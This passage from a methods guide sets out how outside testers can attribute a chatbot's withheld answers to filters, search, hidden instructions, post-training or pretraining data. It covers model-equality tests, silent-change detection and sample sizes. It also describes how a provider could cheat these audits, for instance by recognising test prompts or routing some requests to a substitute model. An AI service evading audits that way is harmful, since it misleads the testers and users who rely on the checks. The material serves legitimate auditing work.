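The comparison between languages comes last because any layer can cause a gap between them. If the service withholds more in Chinese than in English but the downloaded model doesn't, the cause is probably a filter or the search system. The choice of questions can also create a gap. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 English questions, R1 withheld 99.6% of the answers in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. But they had chosen the questions because R1 withheld the answers in English, so the other languages could only score the same or lower.

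### What each kind of control leaves behind

In this table, an outside tester can repeat questions and read the browser's data, and a holder has downloaded the model's parameters.

| Control | Trace | Who can see it | What imitates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The same prompt fails on every run, before any search or text | The user sees the failure, and a tester can often identify the stage | A trained refusal with fixed wording, or a server fault |
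| Output filter | Text appears and vanishes, or reaches the browser but not the screen | The user sometimes, a tester usually | A lost connection |
| Restricted or censored search | Only official sources, where another search engine finds others | A tester | News too recent for independent coverage, or newspapers that keep AI systems out |
| Hidden instruction | The service withholds answers that the same model gives when downloaded | A holder, by comparison | A newer or compressed version of the model |
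| Post-training | The downloaded model withholds facts that its pretrained version contains | A holder, though users see open refusals | Safety training unrelated to the state |
| Censored or state-made pretraining data | The pretrained version lacks the facts or repeats official wording | A holder of the pretrained version | Ordinary ignorance, or the sincere opinions of people who write in that language |

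A tester who can't read the browser's data can try to identify the cause of a refusal from its wording. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* treats an error message or an identical reply to many different prompts as a sign of a filter, and attributes other refusals to the model itself. This is a useful first guess, but it can be wrong. Naseh and colleagues ran one of DeepSeek's small models on their own machines, with no company filter, and it still produced the stock sentence "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

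A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Qiu and colleagues found key terms that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answers. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so the model may have dropped those terms for brevity. Skipped reasoning seems to result from trained-in refusal rather than cause it. When Rager and colleagues forced a model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

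### Dividing up the withheld answers

Suppose a tester puts the same sensitive questions to a chatbot service, a downloaded copy of its model, and the pretrained version of that model. The figures in this example are invented.

| System | Answers withheld | Drop at the next step | Simple attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 60% | 25 points | Filters, search and hidden instructions |
| Downloaded model | 35% | 30 points | Post-training |
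| Pretrained version | 5% | 5 points remain | Pretraining data or ignorance |

The service withholds answers to 60 of 100 questions and the model alone withholds 35. The 25-point difference measures only how far withholding would fall if the company removed the service's extra layers and left the model alone. It doesn't show how many questions the filter blocks, because the filter hides what the model would have said. The filter might block 50 questions, including 25 that the model would have withheld anyway (50 + 35 − 25 = 60), or it might block all 60, including all 35 that the model withholds. If the company kept the filter and undid the post-training instead, withholding might fall by 30 points or not at all.

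The tester can find the overlap by checking how the downloaded model responds to each question the filter blocked. Search complicates the sum because it can also supply facts the model lacks. A filter that adds 35 points and a search system that removes 10 would produce the same 25.

The served model may also differ from the published one. If the service runs a newer version that would withhold 50% by itself, the outer layers add only 10 points, and the tester has wrongly attributed 15 points of the model's own withholding to them.

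The 30 points attributed to post-training may include general caution. Suppose the downloaded model withholds 10% of the matched questions about other countries and its pretrained version withholds 5%. Post-training then adds 5 points even where China isn't involved, leaving 25 specific to China. The pretrained version's 5% is the least comparable figure because it comes from unfinished sentences instead of questions. The tester has to score all three systems on whether the facts appear, not whether they refuse.

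### Checking which model a service runs

To check a service against a downloaded model, the tester collects many answers from both to the same harmless prompts. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, so the tester checks whether the service's answers differ from the downloaded model's by more than the downloaded model's answers differ from one another.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or piece of text:

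distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often those groups are at least as far apart as the original samples.

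With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression. It nearly always detected a switch to a completely different model, but it detected a switch between close relatives in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published versions. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its services passed. The researchers say they shared no results with any provider before publication.

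The test also detected extra training on computer code when the prompts were ordinary Wikipedia passages. It might therefore detect political training with harmless prompts too, which would help because sensitive prompts may trigger a filter.

A cheaper test asks the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the tester can compare how often each one comes up. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five such prompts, 50 times each, to 16 recent models, including ones from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent. For the four models they priced, each check cost less than five US cents and the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

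A mismatch can occur even when the company hasn't swapped the model. When Miao and colleagues added an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" to one DeepSeek model, the test showed a mismatch at least 99% of the time, although the model was the same. A chatbot app usually adds instructions and often search, so it may not match a downloaded copy run without them, even if the underlying model is the same. The company's service for developers gives a fairer comparison because the tester can usually control the settings, but its filters may differ from the app's. A match is more informative than a mismatch, provided the company isn't trying to cheat the test.

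*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers ways a company could cheat, such as using a substitute model for only some requests or treating test prompts differently. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute. In their simulations, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points when the true share was half. Their method assumes that the company treats test prompts like any others, so a company that recognises them can pass the test and still give ordinary users a different model.

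*DiFR* (2025) describes another test for someone with a downloaded copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then checks how the copy ranks the words in the service's answer. If both run the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread.

### Detecting silent changes

A company can change its chatbot without telling anyone, so a comparison made in March may be out of date by April. The tester can apply the same tests to the service's earlier and later answers without needing a downloaded model.

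*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that reveal log probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each next piece of text is. The researchers' program sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the scores. It detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers replied that they couldn't give details, and two didn't reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the working services on the intermediary OpenRouter revealed these scores.

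Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. They set the randomness as low as possible and search for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words. Even a tiny change to the model can then tip it towards one of them. They monitored 53 services for 23 days, collecting three answers a day to each of up to five prompts, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another.

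Neither method can show what changed, and neither is likely to detect a new forbidden word in a filter, because harmless prompts don't trigger it. To monitor censorship, a tester should therefore repeat a fixed set of sensitive questions alongside the harmless prompts. If only the answers to the sensitive questions change, the likely causes are a filter, the search system or a narrow hidden instruction. If the answers to both sets change on the same day, the company has probably updated the model or its general instructions.

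### How many questions to ask

Suppose one system withholds 50% of answers and another 60%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If all the runs were independent, each system would need about:

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² = 385 runs

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Distinguishing 5% from 15% would take only about 138 runs, because results vary less when nearly every answer comes through.

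Runs of the same question aren't independent, however. If a filter has blocked a question four times, a fifth block adds little information. The usual correction is to multiply the number of runs by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of runs per question, and *r* measures how alike those runs are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different questions and 1 if they always have the same result. In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, most input filters were perfectly consistent, so *r* was 1. Their counts for output filters suggest an *r* of very roughly 0.4, though this combines five services that may differ. With *r* at 0.4, the requirements are:

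| Runs per question | Questions for each system | Total runs for each system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 177 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 157 | 15,700 |

Repeating each question more than five or ten times is mostly a waste of money. Even unlimited repetition wouldn't reduce the number of questions needed below 154, and when *r* is 1, the tester needs 385 questions however often they repeat each one.

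These figures assume that each system gets different questions. Asking both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed. If the two systems give different results on 30% of the questions in a single run, about 230 questions are enough.

Questions about the same subject also tend to get similar results, so 200 questions about Tiananmen provide much less information than 200 about different subjects. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by treating each of their 18 topics as a group when calculating margins of error.

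A sample just large enough to detect a 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the invented example, a sample that size would show that the outer layers and post-training both matter, but not which matters more.

### When the company hasn't published the model

Without the parameters, a tester can still read the browser's data, control search, compare languages and watch for changes. Some services for developers also let the tester adjust the filters. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* compared Google's Gemini with its adjustable filters off and at their default setting. The default setting produced far more blocks, especially for questions about political figures from the United States and other developed countries. However, the study lists different versions of Gemini for the two conditions, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. Changing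 only the filter setting would show how much of the difference comes from the filters.

If the browser's data show that filters blocked 40 of the 60 withheld answers, and switching search off makes no difference, the other 20 are harder to explain. They could be due to post-training, pretraining or a hidden instruction. A true answer to a reworded question would show that the model knew that answer, but not whether the company had trained it to withhold the answer or told it to in a hidden instruction.
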